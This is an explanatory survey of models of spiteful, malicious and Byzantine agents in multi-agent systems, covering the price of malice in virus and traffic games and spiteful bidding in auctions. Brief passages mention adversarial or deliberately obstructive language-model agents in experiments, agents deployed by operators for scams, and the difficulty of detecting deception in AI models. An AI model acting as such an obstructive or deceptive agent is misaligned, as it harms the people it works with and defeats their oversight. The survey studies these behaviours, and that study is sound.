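# Deliberately harmful agents in multi-agent systems: models, effects on collective welfare, and defences

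## What makes an agent deliberately harmful, and how the damage is counted

A multi-agent system is a setting where several decision-makers (people, firms, animals or computer programs) share an environment and affect one another's results. Most theory about such systems assumes that each agent either works towards a common goal or looks after itself. A deliberately harmful agent instead acts to leave others worse off, and may accept a loss of its own to do so. Economists, biologists and computer scientists each have their own models of such agents, under names like "spiteful", "malicious" and "Byzantine", and the same word often means different things in different papers.

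A small example shows how the meanings differ. Agents A and B hold 10 units each. A can give up 1 unit to destroy 5 of B's. If A does this, it ends with 9 and B with 5, and nobody receives the 6 missing units.

### Payoff, equilibrium and welfare

An agent's payoff is what it ends up with, here 9 or 10 units for A. Its utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much the agent wants them. A selfish agent maximises its own payoff and is indifferent to everyone else's, so its utility is the same as its payoff, and a selfish A keeps its unit. Collective welfare is the sum of payoffs. When A gives up its unit, collective welfare falls from 20 to 14 if both agents are counted, or from 10 to 5 if only B is.

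If B has the same option and both agents destroy, each ends with 4. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. For selfish agents, the only equilibrium of this game is that neither destroys, because destroying lowers an agent's own payoff by one unit whatever the other does. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* starts from a game of this shape, the Prisoner's Delight, to study how harm that also hurts the agent inflicting it could evolve.

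In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player gains by making the choice that hurts the other. Brafman and Tennenholtz's *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* uses a version in which two agents who keep a rule get 2 each. An agent who breaks it against a rule-keeper gets 10 while the rule-keeper loses 10, and two rule-breakers lose 5 each. Breaking the rule is better for each agent whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both break it and their total is −10, when keeping it would have given them 4. Neither agent wanted the other to suffer, so a terrible collective result is not, by itself, evidence that anyone meant harm.

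The price of anarchy measures this kind of waste as the ratio of social cost in the worst equilibrium of selfish agents to the lowest possible social cost. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) studies a game in which each machine on a network either pays for protection or risks infection by a computer virus. The virus starts at a random machine and spreads through every unprotected machine it can reach. Suppose the network is three machines in a row, protection costs 15 units and an infection costs 21. If only the middle machine buys protection, it pays 15, and each end machine has a one in three chance of losing 21, an expected cost of 7. The total is 29, the lowest possible. If only an end machine buys protection, the other two each face an expected cost of 14, which is less than the 15 they would pay for protection. The protected machine would face a certain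 loss of 21 if it stopped paying. No machine gains by changing its own choice, so this is also an equilibrium, with a total cost of 43. The price of anarchy is therefore 43/29, or about 1.5.

### Six models of a harmful agent

A harmful agent is any agent that deliberately lowers others' welfare, whatever its formal model. In the table, π stands for payoff.

| Model | What governs the agent's behaviour | Does A pay 1 to destroy 5? |
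|---|---|---|
| Spite weight | U_i = π_i − α·(sum of others' payoffs) | Only if α exceeds 0.2 |
| Pure malice | U_i = −(sum of non-malicious agents' payoffs) | Yes, and at any price |
| Byzantine | Nothing: any behaviour is possible | Unknown, so a designer must plan for the worst |
| Lexicographic spite | Own payoff first, others' losses as a tie-breaker | Never |
| Fixed destructive strategy | A rule that the modeller sets in advance | Only if the rule includes it |
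| Biological spite | Natural selection, through −C + RB > 0 | Selection favours it only if R is below −0.2 |

**Spite weight.** A spiteful agent's utility is its own payoff minus α times the total payoff of others. A's utility is 10 − 10α before the act and 9 − 5α afterwards. The change is 5α − 1, so A destroys exactly when α exceeds 0.2. More generally, a spiteful agent destroys when α exceeds its own loss divided by the total loss to others. If A and B both have weights above 0.2 and both have the option, each destroys regardless of what the other does, and their combined payoff falls from 20 to 8.

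Values of α need care when compared, because papers do not all use the same scale. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) gives a bidder's own surplus full weight and subtracts α times the surplus of whichever rival wins. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) does the same but caps α at 1, so the most spiteful bidder cares equally about gaining a unit and about a rival losing one. *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham) gives rivals' losses weight α and the bidder's own profit weight 1 − α. On that scale, A's threshold is 1/6 rather than 0.2, and a bidder with α = 1 ignores its own profit.

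**Pure malice.** At the extreme, a malicious agent's only goal is to lower the welfare of the non-malicious agents. *Congestion Games with Malicious Players* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, 2008) defines its utility as the negative of the sum of the non-malicious players' utilities. Such an agent would spend all 10 of its units to destroy 1 of B's. It still acts strategically, choosing the most damaging response to what the others are doing, so ordinary equilibrium analysis applies to it.

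*Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) describes a variant that takes timing into account. This adversary values the gap between what others could have achieved by cooperating and what they actually get. At any one moment it ranks outcomes as a malicious agent does, but over time it may leave a cooperative arrangement alone, or even accept a loss to keep it going in a fragile state, because a later collapse will destroy more. An observer can therefore infer very little from a quiet period.

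**Byzantine behaviour.** A Byzantine agent may do anything, and a guarantee has to hold against its worst possible behaviour. As Hirota notes, the classical results on Byzantine agreement set limits on what protocols can withstand and specify no utility function for the attacker. The model therefore doesn't determine whether a Byzantine A pays the unit. Engineers can use it without guessing at motives, but it doesn't help anyone predict behaviour or decide how large a deterrent must be.

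**A fixed destructive strategy.** Moscibroda and colleagues call their attackers Byzantine, but give them a definite aim, to maximise everyone else's cost, and a single tactic, to claim protection they don't have. Suppose the middle machine in the three-machine network makes this false claim. The end machines then calculate an expected cost of 7 each and stay unprotected. Because the virus can actually reach all three machines from any starting point, each end machine loses 21, and their joint cost is 42 instead of the 14 they expected. Fixing the tactic makes the damage easy to calculate, but a different tactic might do more damage.

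**Lexicographic spite.** Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, study agents who maximise their own payoff first and try to reduce others' payoffs only when doing so leaves their own unchanged. Their equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium with one added requirement, that any deviation which hurts somebody and leaves the deviating agent's payoff unchanged must also help somebody else. In the opening case, such an agent never pays, even if the unit would destroy 5,000, but it always destroys if the price is zero. This mild form of spite matters because free opportunities to do harm are common enough. A losing bidder, for example, may pay nothing to push up the winner's price, and Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, built an experiment around such opportunities.

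**Biological spite.** Biologists classify a behaviour by its effect on the lifetime reproductive success of the actor and the recipient. *War and peace*, a review of social interactions in infections, sets out the usual four categories: mutual benefit (both gain), selfishness (the actor gains and the recipient loses), altruism (the actor loses and the recipient gains) and spite (both lose). Under W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours a trait when −C + RB > 0, where C is the cost to the actor, B is the effect on the recipient and R is their genetic relatedness. If C = 1 and B = −5, selection favours the trait only if R is below −0.2. The calculation is the same as for the spite weight, with −R in place of α.

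*Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) explains that negative relatedness requires the actor to be able to aim its harm at individuals who resemble it less than the bystanders who benefit from the reduced competition. Suppose that the actor shares a gene with a victim with probability 0.10 and with a bystander with probability 0.25. Its relatedness to the victim is then (0.10 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = −0.2. An animal that harms at random has a relatedness of zero to its victims, so spite cannot evolve. This account does not require the actor to want anything. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* therefore distinguishes evolutionary spite from psychological spite, and the spite weight α belongs to the psychological kind.

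### Free riders, faults, saboteurs and punishers

Many agents cause losses without being deliberately harmful. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a formal definition of intention that can help tell them apart from agents that are. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would find some other action just as good were that action guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, a robot surgeon operates to save a patient, but the patient dies. The robot would not find withholding surgery just as good if the patient were guaranteed to die that way too, so it did not intend the death.

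The same test applies to the opening case. If a spiteful A is assured that B will lose 5 units anyway, A keeps its unit, because the purpose of paying was to make B lose. A fare-dodger who is assured that the bus company will lose the price of a ticket anyway still does not buy one, because free riders want to keep their money and the loss to others is a by-product. A faulty agent also fails the test, because the loss plays no part in why it acted.

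Researchers often use the words more loosely. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) study groups of language models that answer questions together. They count both adversarial agents and "faulty" ones, which follow the protocol but make mistakes, as Byzantine because the other agents cannot tell the two apart. The "faulty" agent in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), by contrast, is deliberately obstructive, since the experimenters set it up to stall the scheduling of a meeting by replying promptly with excuses. Brafman and Tennenholtz call an agent "malicious" if it merely breaks a social rule for its own gain, while the agents in their system that do set out to minimise another agent's payoff are the designer's own punishers.

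The intention test alone does not identify agents that want harm for its own sake. A trader who smashes a competitor's stall to win its customers also passes, because the trader would not act if the stall were going to collapse anyway. A second test is whether the agent would still act if the other's loss brought it no later benefit. The trader would not, and neither would an agent that punishes purely to deter, if nobody could learn from the punishment. Both are selfish agents that use harm as a means.

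Auction theorists mostly do not distinguish saboteurs, who harm rivals for profit, from bidders who want the damage itself. Morgan and colleagues say that their α may reflect envy or "a shrewd calculation", and Brandt and colleagues mention closed markets, where a competitor's loss is likely to bring a bidder future gains. One parameter can represent both kinds of bidder because they behave identically within a single auction. Outside it, the difference matters for defence, because taking away the profit stops a saboteur but not an agent bent on damage. Moscibroda and colleagues observe that their Byzantine players, who are of the second kind, do not respond to rules or financial incentives.

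For AI agents, a definition of deliberate harm also has to specify whose intention counts. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) reserves "intentional harm" for cases in which a malicious operator deploys an agent to cause the harm. A program that runs romance scams may have no malicious aim of its own, but its operator certainly does.

### Inferring the motive from the act

Someone who sees only that A gave up 1 unit and B lost 5 can rule out lexicographic spite, as well as a selfish agent that understood its options and expected nothing in return. A may still have a spite weight above 0.2, be malicious, be following a fixed rule or have a bug. It may also be retaliating because B stole from it the day before, or expect to earn more than 1 unit from B's weakness next week.

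A may also be envious rather than spiteful. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reviews models of inequity aversion, in which people dislike gaps between their own payoff and others'. If B had started with 20 units, the act would have narrowed A's shortfall from 10 units to 6. An envious agent would have done this if it disliked each unit of shortfall more than losing 0.25 units of its own. If both had started with the same amount, the same agent would not have harmed B, because it would have lost a unit and created a gap, whereas a spiteful agent would have harmed B in both cases.

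Experiments can exploit such differences, with partial success. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six games in which they could pay 10 pence to remove money, usually 30 pence, from another player. The games varied in whether the other player had stolen, whether a computer had made that choice, and who would end up ahead. Each of nine strategies, such as deterrence, revenge, equalising and never punishing, implied a different pattern of twelve decisions. Only 59% of participants matched any pattern exactly, and most of them never punished. The 321 who matched another pattern made up 16% of the sample. Even abstaining was ambiguous, because 72% of the never-punishers said they would have reduced someone's bonus had it been free. Their response to price resembles the lexicographic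 pattern, though some of them may have had fairness in mind.

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, separated retribution from deterrence by including games in which the punished player would never learn of the punishment, so it could not teach a lesson. The 111 men in the punishing role still paid to punish unfair treatment, and they paid more when a person had chosen the unfair split than when a computer had. Deterrence therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and neither can a general taste for lowering others' payoffs, which would not depend on who chose the split. The deterrence motives that participants reported tracked their behaviour, but the retributive motives they reported did not. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, conclude from a wider body of evidence that much punishment serves to equalise or raise the punisher's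 standing relative to the target, so a good deal of what looks like norm enforcement is close to rivalry.

Better experiments can only partly reveal an agent's intentions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's behaviour does not uniquely determine both what it wants and how it plans, even if one observes it in every environment, and that preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem. A's act is equally consistent with a competent agent that wishes B ill and a very bad planner that wishes B well. To choose between them, an observer has to make an assumption about A's rationality that the behaviour cannot supply. This is usually easy with people, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that it is harder with language models than with animals,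 because one can make a reasonable guess at an animal's basic drives, while a model's goals and beliefs are both frequently uncertain.

### Whose losses count

Theorists avoid this problem by stipulating the motive, but they still have to decide whose payoffs to include in the total. Moscibroda and colleagues leave out the attackers' payoffs because an attacker could otherwise lower the total as far as it liked by raising its own costs. If A burned 100 units of its own, the measured damage would be 100, all of it self-inflicted, and B would be unaffected. They also see no particular reason for a system to care about its attackers' costs. Babaioff and colleagues likewise count only the non-malicious players, and they compare the same players before and after the others turn malicious, so that counting fewer players is not mistaken for a loss of welfare.

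The exclusion works less well when every agent is a little spiteful, as in many auction models, because it leaves no one to count. In that case it makes sense to add up everyone's payoffs and leave out the satisfaction they get from spite. Suppose A has a spite weight of 1.5 and B is selfish. When A destroys the 5 units, its utility rises by 6.5 and B's falls by 5, so adding up utilities would count the destruction as an improvement.

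The choice of baseline matters as much. The price of anarchy compares selfish agents with the best possible outcome. The price of malice compares a selfish population with one in which some members are malicious, although definitions vary. If a malicious player replaces one of the selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma above, it breaks the rule just as the selfish player did, and the other player still ends with −5. The other player's loss is 7 units relative to the cooperative outcome and zero relative to the selfish baseline.

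## How much malicious players cost a selfish population: results from game theory

Game theorists have calculated the damage from malicious players mainly in two settings: the spread of a computer virus and the choice of routes through a congested network. The effect on the selfish players ranges from very large losses to small gains. Most of the variation comes from differences in what the selfish players know and in the shape of the network.

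### The virus game on a grid

Moscibroda and colleagues analyse the virus game on a rectangular grid of n machines, each connected to its direct neighbours. Protection costs 1 and an infection costs L. The expected cost to machine i is

cost_i = a_i + (1 − a_i)·L·k_i/n

where a_i is 1 if the machine buys protection and 0 if it doesn't. The number k_i is the size of the machine's unprotected group, meaning all the unprotected machines that the virus can reach from it, itself included. The virus starts at a random machine, so it hits the group with probability k_i/n. A selfish player is indifferent about protection when its group has n/L members, because its expected loss is then exactly 1. In any larger group, it would rather pay.

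With n = 100 and L = 20, the critical group size is 5. Suppose the machines are arranged in 20 columns of 5 and every second column buys protection. Each of the other ten columns is then an unprotected group of 5, and each machine in it expects to lose 20 × 5/100 = 1.0. These machines gain nothing by buying protection, and a protected machine that gave it up would join a larger group and expect to lose more than 1. The arrangement is therefore an equilibrium, with a total cost of 100.

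A planner could do better by protecting machines in a checkerboard pattern, which isolates every unprotected machine. The fifty protected machines would lose 1 each and the other fifty would expect to lose 0.2 each, for a total of 60. Selfishness therefore wastes at least 40 units even without an attacker. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that on such grids the price of anarchy grows with the cube root of n/L.

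### Liars whom nobody suspects

Suppose one machine in a protected column is malicious and falsely claims to be protected. It joins the unprotected columns on either side into one group of 5 + 5 + 1 = 11. Each of the ten selfish machines in that group now expects to lose 20 × 11/100 = 2.2 instead of 1.0.

The selfish machines don't react because they don't know their actual costs. Moscibroda and colleagues therefore distinguish a player's perceived cost, which it calculates from its beliefs about the others, from its actual cost. They define a Byzantine Nash equilibrium as a state in which no selfish player can lower its perceived cost by changing only its own choice. The social cost is the sum of the selfish players' actual costs. The grid is still in equilibrium in this sense, although its 99 selfish machines believe their total cost is 99 when it is actually 111.

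Further liars do more damage than the first. A second one in the next protected column extends the group to 17 machines, and the total for the 98 selfish players rises to 134. With nine liars, one in each protected column that separates two unprotected ones, the virus can reach all ten unprotected columns, and the total for the remaining 91 selfish players reaches 631. Each new liar adds a column to the group and raises the risk for everyone already in it, so the damage grows roughly with the square of the number of liars. Two liars do less damage if they are in the same column, where they create a group of only 12 machines and a total of 112.

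Moscibroda and colleagues define the price of malice as the cost of the worst equilibrium with b liars, divided by the lowest possible social cost and then by the ordinary price of anarchy. A value of 1 means that the liars make no difference. When nobody suspects that there are liars, the price of malice grows in proportion to 1 + b²/L + b³/(sL), where s is the number of selfish players. Once b reaches L/2 − 1, it levels off at a value proportional to L, because a selfish player's cost is about 1 without liars and at most L with them.

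A malicious player can also keep the population from ever settling down by repeatedly changing its claim about whether it is protected. It claims to have dropped its protection, waits for a neighbour to buy some, and then claims to be protected again, so the neighbour gives its protection up. One such player can keep this going forever on a simple chain of machines but not on a network where every machine connects to every other, while two can do it on any network.

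### Liars whom everybody fears

The results change if the selfish players know how many liars there are but not where they are. Moscibroda and colleagues assume that such players are extremely risk-averse, so each minimises the highest cost it could face under any placement of the liars.

With one liar on the example grid, the machines in an unprotected column of 5 no longer accept the risk, because the liar could join their column to another and form a group of 11. In one equilibrium, the middle machine of each unprotected column also buys protection, which leaves groups of 2. A single liar can join two of these into a group of 5 at most, so the worst-case expected loss is 1.0 again. If the liar is one of those middle machines, 59 selfish machines pay for protection, 4 expect to lose 1.0 each and the other 36 expect to lose 0.4 each. The costs for the 99 selfish machines total 77.4, or 0.78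 each, compared with 1.0 each when everyone was selfish, so the liar's presence leaves them better off.

Moscibroda and colleagues call the inverse of the price of malice the "fear factor". Their theorem for aware players shows that the price can't fall below √π/48, which caps the possible gain at a factor of about 27 but doesn't prove that there is one. Dabrowski (2006), in *A Review of The Price of Malice and the Price of Anarchy*, objects that the proofs use different equilibria for the unaware and the aware players without justifying the choice. This doesn't undermine results about how bad outcomes can get, since one bad equilibrium is enough to establish those. But a single favourable equilibrium isn't enough to establish a benefit, because the price of malice compares worst cases.

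On the example grid, the worst equilibrium improves when there is a single liar. An aware player can always buy protection for 1, so in equilibrium its worst-case cost, and therefore its actual cost, is at most 1. In the column equilibrium without liars, every player has a cost of 1. With a single liar, some machines always remain unprotected in groups small enough that their cost is less than 1.

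The benefit disappears when this grid has five or more liars. An unprotected machine could then be in a group of at least 6 even if every selfish neighbour had protection, so every selfish player buys protection and pays 1, as much as in the equilibrium without liars.

*The Price of Malice* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2009), the journal version of the paper, ties the improvement to "highly risk-averse" players. But awareness alone is enough to produce some precaution here, even in a player who averages over the possible positions of one liar. In the column equilibrium, 50 machines claim protection, and 10 of them border a typical unprotected column. A player in that column therefore expects to lose 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 2.2 = 1.24, which is more than the cost of protection.

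The effect is weaker, however, and fades as the population grows. On a grid of 200 columns with L = 200, the critical group size is still 5, but the probability that the liar is a player's neighbour is only 2%, and the expected loss is 1.02. A player who plans for the worst case still assumes a loss of 2.2. Moscibroda and colleagues expected that players would have less reason to cooperate if they knew the liars' approximate locations or statistical distribution.

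### Malicious traffic

In a congestion game, players choose routes through a network, and the delay on each road rises with the traffic on it. Babaioff and colleagues model traffic as a continuous flow in which a malicious player controls a small share and tries to maximise everyone else's delay. Their price of malice is the percentage by which the others' delay rises for each 1% of traffic that turns malicious, as the malicious share approaches zero.

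Suppose five parallel roads lead to a destination, each carries one unit of traffic, and the delay on each equals its traffic. Links without any delay run from the end of each road to the start of the next. Ordinary drivers have no use for these links, but a malicious driver can use them to take all five roads in turn. If 10% of the traffic is malicious, each road carries 0.9 units of ordinary traffic and 0.5 units of malicious traffic, so its delay rises from 1 to 1.4. The price of malice is 4, because 10% of the traffic has caused a 40% slowdown. With m roads, the price of malice is d(m − 1), where d is the largest percentage by which a road's delay rises when its traffic rises by 1%.

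A malicious player can also keep selfish drivers from settling into a stable traffic pattern. Babaioff and colleagues give an example with two identical roads, each with a delay equal to the square of its traffic, where half the traffic is malicious. The attacker does the most damage by joining the busier road. The ordinary drivers then move to the other road, which gives the attacker a reason to follow them. An equilibrium exists only if the attacker chooses its road at random.

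Malice can be almost harmless when no route crosses all the others. *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009) studies parallel roads whose delays rise linearly with traffic. The non-malicious traffic isn't selfish but is directed by a single planner, who tries to minimise its total delay. The paper defines the "cost of malice" as the total delay of the planner's traffic, divided by the delay the same share of traffic would face if the planner controlled everything. If the malicious share is ε, this ratio is at most 1 + ε/2, so an attacker with 10% of the traffic can add at most 5% to the delay of the planner's traffic.

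The attacker can do no better than to drive selfishly. Selfish drivers crowd onto the quickest roads, which are also where the planner's own traffic is most exposed to extra delay. But the result is fragile, because, as Chakrabarty and colleagues point out, adding a single path that uses every road makes the cost of malice proportional to the number of roads.

*The Price of Malice in Linear Congestion Games* (Roth, 2008) and *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (Gairing, 2008) also study delays that rise linearly with congestion. Gairing's players are separate individuals, each malicious with a known probability. The selfish ones minimise their expected delay and are not especially risk-averse. Let Δ be the expected number of malicious players. If everyone is equally likely to be malicious, the delay in the worst equilibrium can be at least (Δ + 2) times the optimum, and is never more than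 [Δ + (3 + √(5 + 4Δ))/2] times the optimum.

For the purely selfish game, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, put the corresponding figure at 5/2. Dividing by it gives a price of malice between 1.2 and 1.6 when players expect one malicious player, and between 2.8 and 3.6 when they expect five. The price of malice therefore grows linearly with the number of attackers, whereas it grew with the square for unsuspecting players in the virus game. Gairing's lower bound again comes from a game in which a malicious player can occupy every resource at once. In all these models, large losses depend on the attacker having such an option, which ordinary users would never choose, so a designer who can remove it removes most of the danger.

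### A population that is slightly spiteful

A population in which everyone is slightly spiteful poses a different problem from one with a few dedicated attackers. Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, model drivers who each minimise their own delay plus some multiple of the extra delay they cause others. The multiple is positive for altruistic drivers and negative for spiteful ones, and the spite weight α is the size of the negative multiple. They show that when delays are linear, the price of anarchy is at most 4/(3 − 2α − α²). This bound is 4/3 for selfish drivers (α = 0) and 1.56 for α = 0.2, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1.

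Two roads are enough to reach the bound. One has a fixed delay of 0.8, and the other has a delay equal to the share of traffic that uses it. Selfish drivers fill the second road until its delay is also 0.8. Drivers with α = 0.2 keep joining it after that, because they value slowing the others down, and they stop only when all the traffic is there and the delay is 1.0. The best arrangement puts 40% of the traffic on the second road, for an average delay of 0.64. The price of anarchy is therefore 1.0/0.64 = 1.56, of which selfishness alone accounts for a factor of 0.8/0.64 = 1.25. Compared with a selfish population, mild spite increases the average delay by 25%.

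*Price of anarchy in congestion games with altruistic/spiteful players* extends this line of work to games with individual players, where delays have a fixed part and a part proportional to traffic, and adds an upper bound for sufficiently spiteful players. Such bounds describe the worst possible network. The economist Milchtaich distinguishes them from the question of how the material outcome of a given game changes as its players become more spiteful or altruistic.

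The measures compare different quantities, so their values are not directly comparable. For example, the 40% slowdown on the five roads is a price of 4 under Babaioff and colleagues' definition but 1.4 as a simple ratio of delays.

| Measure | Situation with harmful players | Baseline | Value if they have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of malice, Moscibroda and colleagues | Worst equilibrium with b liars, relative to the optimum | Worst selfish equilibrium, relative to the optimum | 1 |
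| Price of malice, Gairing | Worst equilibrium with Δ malicious players expected, relative to the optimum | Worst selfish equilibrium, relative to the optimum | 1 |
| Price of malice, Babaioff and colleagues | Delay when a very small share of traffic is malicious | Delay on the same network with selfish traffic only | 0 |
| Cost of malice, Chakrabarty and colleagues | Cost to planned traffic that faces an attacker | The same share of the optimal cost | 1 |
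| Price of anarchy with spite, Chen and Kempe | Worst equilibrium when everyone is spiteful | The optimum | 4/3 at most, with linear delays |

Babaioff and colleagues criticise the first definition because the two worst cases it compares may come from different networks, so a price below 1 wouldn't show that any particular population had gained from malice. Their own definition avoids this problem, but it describes only the effect of introducing a small amount of malice.

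### Why malice can help

The price can be negative even on a single network, an effect Babaioff and colleagues called the windfall of malice. Their example builds on Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because each driver uses it for private advantage. Two routes lead from start to finish, each with one stretch that has a fixed delay of 1 and one congestible stretch whose delay is half the traffic on it. A shortcut lets drivers combine the two congestible stretches and skip both fixed ones. It has two lanes, each with a delay equal to its traffic. With one unit of selfish traffic, everyone takes the shortcut and has a total delay of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the shortcut were closed, traffic would split evenly between the two routes and everyone's delay would be 1.25.

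A malicious driver takes both congestible stretches and weaves through both lanes of the shortcut, since that slows the most people. This makes the shortcut less attractive, and some of the ordinary drivers return to the original routes, where they delay one another less. With 10% of the traffic malicious, the delay for everyone else falls from 1.5 to about 1.48. The price of malice is −1/9 in this case, and −d/9 if the delays rise with the d-th power of traffic, so steeper delays make the windfall larger. The windfall also depends on the details of the network, and Babaioff and colleagues note that the standard Braess network, without the additional lane, produces none.

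The result also depends on the attacker being short-sighted. The malicious player in this model does the most damage it can to the existing traffic, without considering that drivers will change routes in response. If it committed to driving exactly like the selfish traffic it replaced, the others would still need 1.5. An attacker that anticipated their response could therefore always avoid helping them. The patient adversary that Hirota describes, which leaves a fragile arrangement alone for as long as that serves its purpose, would easily see this.

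Gairing's largest windfall can occur without risk aversion or steep delays. Three players each choose between a short route of two resources and a long route of three, and the delay on each resource equals the number of its users. If all three take their short routes, they share no resources and each has a delay of 2. If all three take their long routes, each has a delay of 5. A player who switched to its short route would still have a delay of 5, so this worse outcome is also an equilibrium. Now suppose each player has a small probability p of being malicious, in which case it occupies all six resources. This adds more expected delay to the long route than to the short one, because the long route uses more resources. The only remaining equilibrium is for everyone to take the short route, with an expected delay of 2 + 4p.

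The delay has fallen from 5 to just over 2, and Gairing proves that the improvement in such games with linear delays is never more than a factor of 5/2. But this compares worst equilibria, and whether malice helps or hurts players depends on which equilibrium they started in. If they were already using their short routes, the threat only raises their delay, by 4p.

Babaioff and colleagues also sketch a three-player prisoner's dilemma with a third option, "inspect", which lowers the payoff of the player who chooses it and of anyone who is defecting. A selfish player won't inspect, but a malicious one will, and with suitable payoffs the other two then do best to cooperate. In a related case from evolutionary models, purely destructive agents called jokers seem to help cooperation.

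In *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems*, Schmid (2007) suggests that designers could use the fear factor by adding malicious agents to a system, or threatening its users with them, where the price of anarchy is high and the price of malice is below 1. Where the price of malice is high, designers have to protect the system against malicious behaviour, for example by requiring logins. Engineers can also design networks that keep working when a limited number of nodes are Byzantine.

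Adding attackers is rarely the best way to get this benefit, though, because in these examples the benefit comes from a change in incentives that a designer could make directly. Closing the shortcut in the Braess network reduces the delay to 1.25, while 10% malicious traffic reduces it only to 1.48. In Gairing's game, a tiny toll on each resource breaks the tie just as well, without the risk of meeting an attacker. Where the benefit comes from players' fear, designers may even be able to get it without an attacker. *Improving Selfish Routing for Risk-Averse Players* considers how to use drivers' aversion to uncertain delays to reduce congestion, in a model whose players are all selfish.

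## Spiteful bidders and the limits of incentives: results from mechanism design

A designer who closes a road or charges a toll is doing mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules of a game so that the players' own interests lead to a good outcome. The standard results assume selfish players. Much of the work on players who also want one another to lose concerns auctions.

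### How a losing bidder can do harm for free

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to a selfish bidder B. B's bid affects whether B wins but not the price B pays after winning, so B wants to win exactly when the highest rival bid is below 10. A bid of 10 achieves this whatever the others do. Bidding 12 instead would change the outcome only if the highest rival bid were between 10 and 12, and B would then win at a loss. Bidding 8 would change the outcome only if the highest rival bid were between 8 and 10, and B would then miss a profitable purchase.

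In this design, a loser's bid sets the winner's price, so a spiteful loser can reduce the winner's profit. In an example from Sharma and Sandholm, the item is worth 5 to A and 10 to B. If both bid truthfully, B pays 5 and makes a profit of 5. If A bids 8 instead, B still wins but makes a profit of only 2. A's own profit is zero either way, so even an agent with lexicographic spite would bid 8.

Overbidding costs A nothing only if B is sure to bid more than 8, and B may have reason not to. *Spite and Counter-Spite in Auctions* (Nishimura, Cason and colleagues, 2007) analyses bidders who know one another's values and concludes that those with high values will underbid to counter a spiteful rival. If A bids 8, B can bid just below 8 and leave A to pay nearly 8 for an item worth 5. B gives up a profit of 2 to make A lose almost 3, which is worthwhile if B's spite weight is above about two-thirds.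 If A bids 9.5, B gives up only 0.5 to make A lose almost 4.5, so a weight of just over 0.11 is enough.

### What spite does to bids, prices and profits

Bidders usually don't know one another's values. Brandt and colleagues model this case with bidders who each maximise

U = (1 − α)·(own profit) − α·(rivals' profit)

An α of 0.25 here corresponds to a spite weight of 1/3 on the scale that gives a bidder's own profit full weight.

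Suppose two bidders each have a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and both follow the same bidding rule b(v), which increases with v. We can find the equilibrium by examining what happens when a bidder with value v raises its bid by a tiny amount ε.

- **Benefit.** With probability 1 − v, the rival has the higher value and wins, and it now pays ε more. This is worth αε(1 − v) to the bidder.
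- **Cost.** The bidder now also beats a rival who would have bid very slightly more. If b′ is the slope of the bidding rule, the probability of this is ε/b′. Such a rival has almost the same value, so by winning it would have lost b − v. The bidder now takes that loss itself, at a cost of (1 − α)(b − v), and forgoes the satisfaction of seeing the rival take it, worth α(b − v). The total cost is b − v.

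In equilibrium the two effects balance, so α(1 − v) = (b − v)/b′. The straight line that satisfies this is

b(v) = (v + α)/(1 + α)

With α = 0.25, a bidder with a value of 0.4 bids 0.65/1.25 = 0.52, and one with a value of 0.8 bids 0.84. Bidders with low values overbid the most because, as Morgan and colleagues explain, they are the most likely to set someone else's price. They also risk winning at a loss, which happens to the bidder with a value of 0.4 whenever its rival's value is between 0.25 and 0.4.

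Brandt and colleagues found that the equilibrium bid doesn't depend on the number of bidders. A small increase in a bid matters only when all rivals but one have bid less, and the bidder then faces the remaining rival as it would in a two-bidder auction. An open ascending auction doesn't prevent spiteful overbidding either. In the equilibrium that Morgan and colleagues describe, bidders drop out at their true values while three or more remain, but the last two overbid as they would in a sealed auction, and the seller's expected revenue is the same in both formats.

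In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, two such bidders each bid v/(2 − α). The table compares the two formats, with profits summed over both bidders.

| α | Second-price revenue | Bidders' profits | First-price revenue | Bidders' profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
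| 1 (only the rival's loss matters) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

Revenue and profits add up to 0.67 in every row because, among equally spiteful bidders, those who value the item more still bid more, so it always goes to the one who values it most. The bidders lose exactly as much as the seller gains, so this kind of spite lowers collective welfare only if the seller is left out of the total.

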